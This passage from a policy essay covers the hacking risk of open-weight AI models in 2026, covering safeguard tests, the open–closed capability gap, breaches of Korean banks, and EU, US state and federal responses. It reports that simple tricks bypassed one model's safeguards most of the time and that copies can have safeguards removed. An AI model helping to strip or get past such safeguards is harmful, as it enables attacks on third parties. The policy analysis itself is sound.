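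Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks without human help about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the US testing centre also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

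Open-weight models still trail closed ones at hacking. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 in the upper part of AISI's newer range. Defenders therefore have about half a year after a closed model first gains a new hacking ability before anyone can download a comparable model. Whether that is enough time depends on how fast organisations fix their systems. The Korean breaches came only about a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released.

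Those breaches are the clearest evidence so far that open-weight models contribute to serious harm, but they do not show how much risk the models added. Besides V4.1-Flash, the attacker used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions, so closed models alone might have been enough. But the developer of a closed model could have noticed the activity and blocked the account, while nobody could cut off a copy of V4.1-Flash on the attacker's own computer. Low cost may also have mattered. In AISI's tests, one long run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

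### Rules in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from providing technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on their models. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

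The exemption is therefore widest for the models least likely to cause serious harm, which makes sense when most of that harm would fall on outsiders. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because a small model trained on another model's answers could be more dangerous than a large one trained years earlier.

American state laws mostly distinguish developers by size rather than by whether they release model weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties starting in January 2027. Both reserve their main requirements for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company could publish an equally dangerous model with fewer obligations. Axios reported that Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill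 that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

AI Frontiers objects that rules with such thresholds abruptly disadvantage open models. A closed developer can show that it monitors its users and blocks the dangerous ones, but a developer that has published its weights cannot, so it faces uncertain liability for what strangers do. The worked example supports this objection insofar as liability makes a developer pay for harm without crediting it for users' gains. It does not support leaving s close to zero, because the developer would then publish the harmful model too.

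### The 2026 dispute in Washington

Kimi K3's near-frontier performance in July 2026 alarmed American officials, who were already accusing Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Atlantic Council, which opposed a ban on Chinese open models, said some of the measures under discussion could have amounted to one.

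On 24 July, well over a hundred companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Nvidia's chief executive had promoted and Microsoft published. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have, that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws.

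Most of the signatories gain from cheap models in one of the ways that platform theory describes:

- Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips.
- Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers.
- Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI sell access to open models.
- DoorDash and Uber can use cheap models in their own services.
- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks, including attacks that use AI.

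Anthropic, which did not sign, earns its money from closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open models could lead to rules that protect the largest companies from competition. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against evidence, such as the government test results, from people who sell neither kind of model.

Three days after the letter, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called this statement ambiguous and noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. GLM-5.3 was released within weeks. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because law-abiding American businesses are unlikely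 to be the ones committing crimes with them. The argument is persuasive, since no American ban would have stopped the attack on the Korean banks. Amodei instead supported limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

By mid-October, the US government had not imposed a general ban or new trade restrictions on Chinese developers over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Z.ai was already on a US trade blacklist, but Nvidia still published a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

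In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. They compared these models to Huawei telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and good enough, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. They argued that a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower because companies can rename it and build it into other products. An American open-weight model would solve the problem of dependence on China, but it would not change the risk of misuse.

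### Which of the older tools still work

| Tool | Example from PCs and consoles | Counterpart for open weights | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nintendo licensed each game | Tests before the weights are public | Developers in other countries |
| Liability | Console makers sued sellers of unlicensed games and chips | Victims or states sue the developer | Proof, and foreign courts |
| Recall | Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3 | None for existing copies | Everyone who kept the files |
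| Certification | Nintendo's seal of quality | Lists of tested models, rules for government buyers | People who want an unsafe model |

Approval has the best counterpart because it comes before publication, while the developer still controls the model. Z.ai tried a voluntary form of approval when it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that this did little to strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai was also judging its own product, and failing the model would have meant giving up the benefits of releasing it. Nintendo's approval worked better because a bad game cost Nintendo money.

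A government could give the developer the motive it lacks. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). AI Frontiers would instead presume that developers may publish unless there is good evidence of unacceptable risk, but would accept outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. The two sides are closer on testing than their public quarrel suggests, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof and whether a government may stop a release after a bad result.

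Any such test has to cover copies whose safeguards someone has removed, because criminals would use those copies. It also has to cover models from foreign developers. Nintendo could block any game because every console contained its lock, but the US government has no comparable control over what a Chinese company publishes. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they would endanger it too. Without such an agreement, an American approval rule would mainly restrict American developers, and the strongest open-weight models would still come from China.

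Liability is more useful against companies that offer a model to the public than against its original developer. An inference provider or app maker has customers, records and often a local office, and it can add safeguards at a reasonable cost. Courts could also hold a developer responsible for skipping tests that others in the industry perform, which would be easier to prove than exactly how much the model contributed to a crime.

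Recalling an open-weight model does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because an attacker who already has the files can keep using them. Honest companies can replace the model, though the House committees say this may take months.

Certification can help a bank or government office choose a model tested for hidden flaws. Like Nintendo's seal, it protects the buyer, but it doesn't protect other people from attacks that use uncertified models. The most useful precedent for protecting them is the PC security industry, which defended machines without controlling who wrote the viruses. If defenders get early access to the best closed models, they can use them to repair their systems in the half-year before open-weight models catch up.
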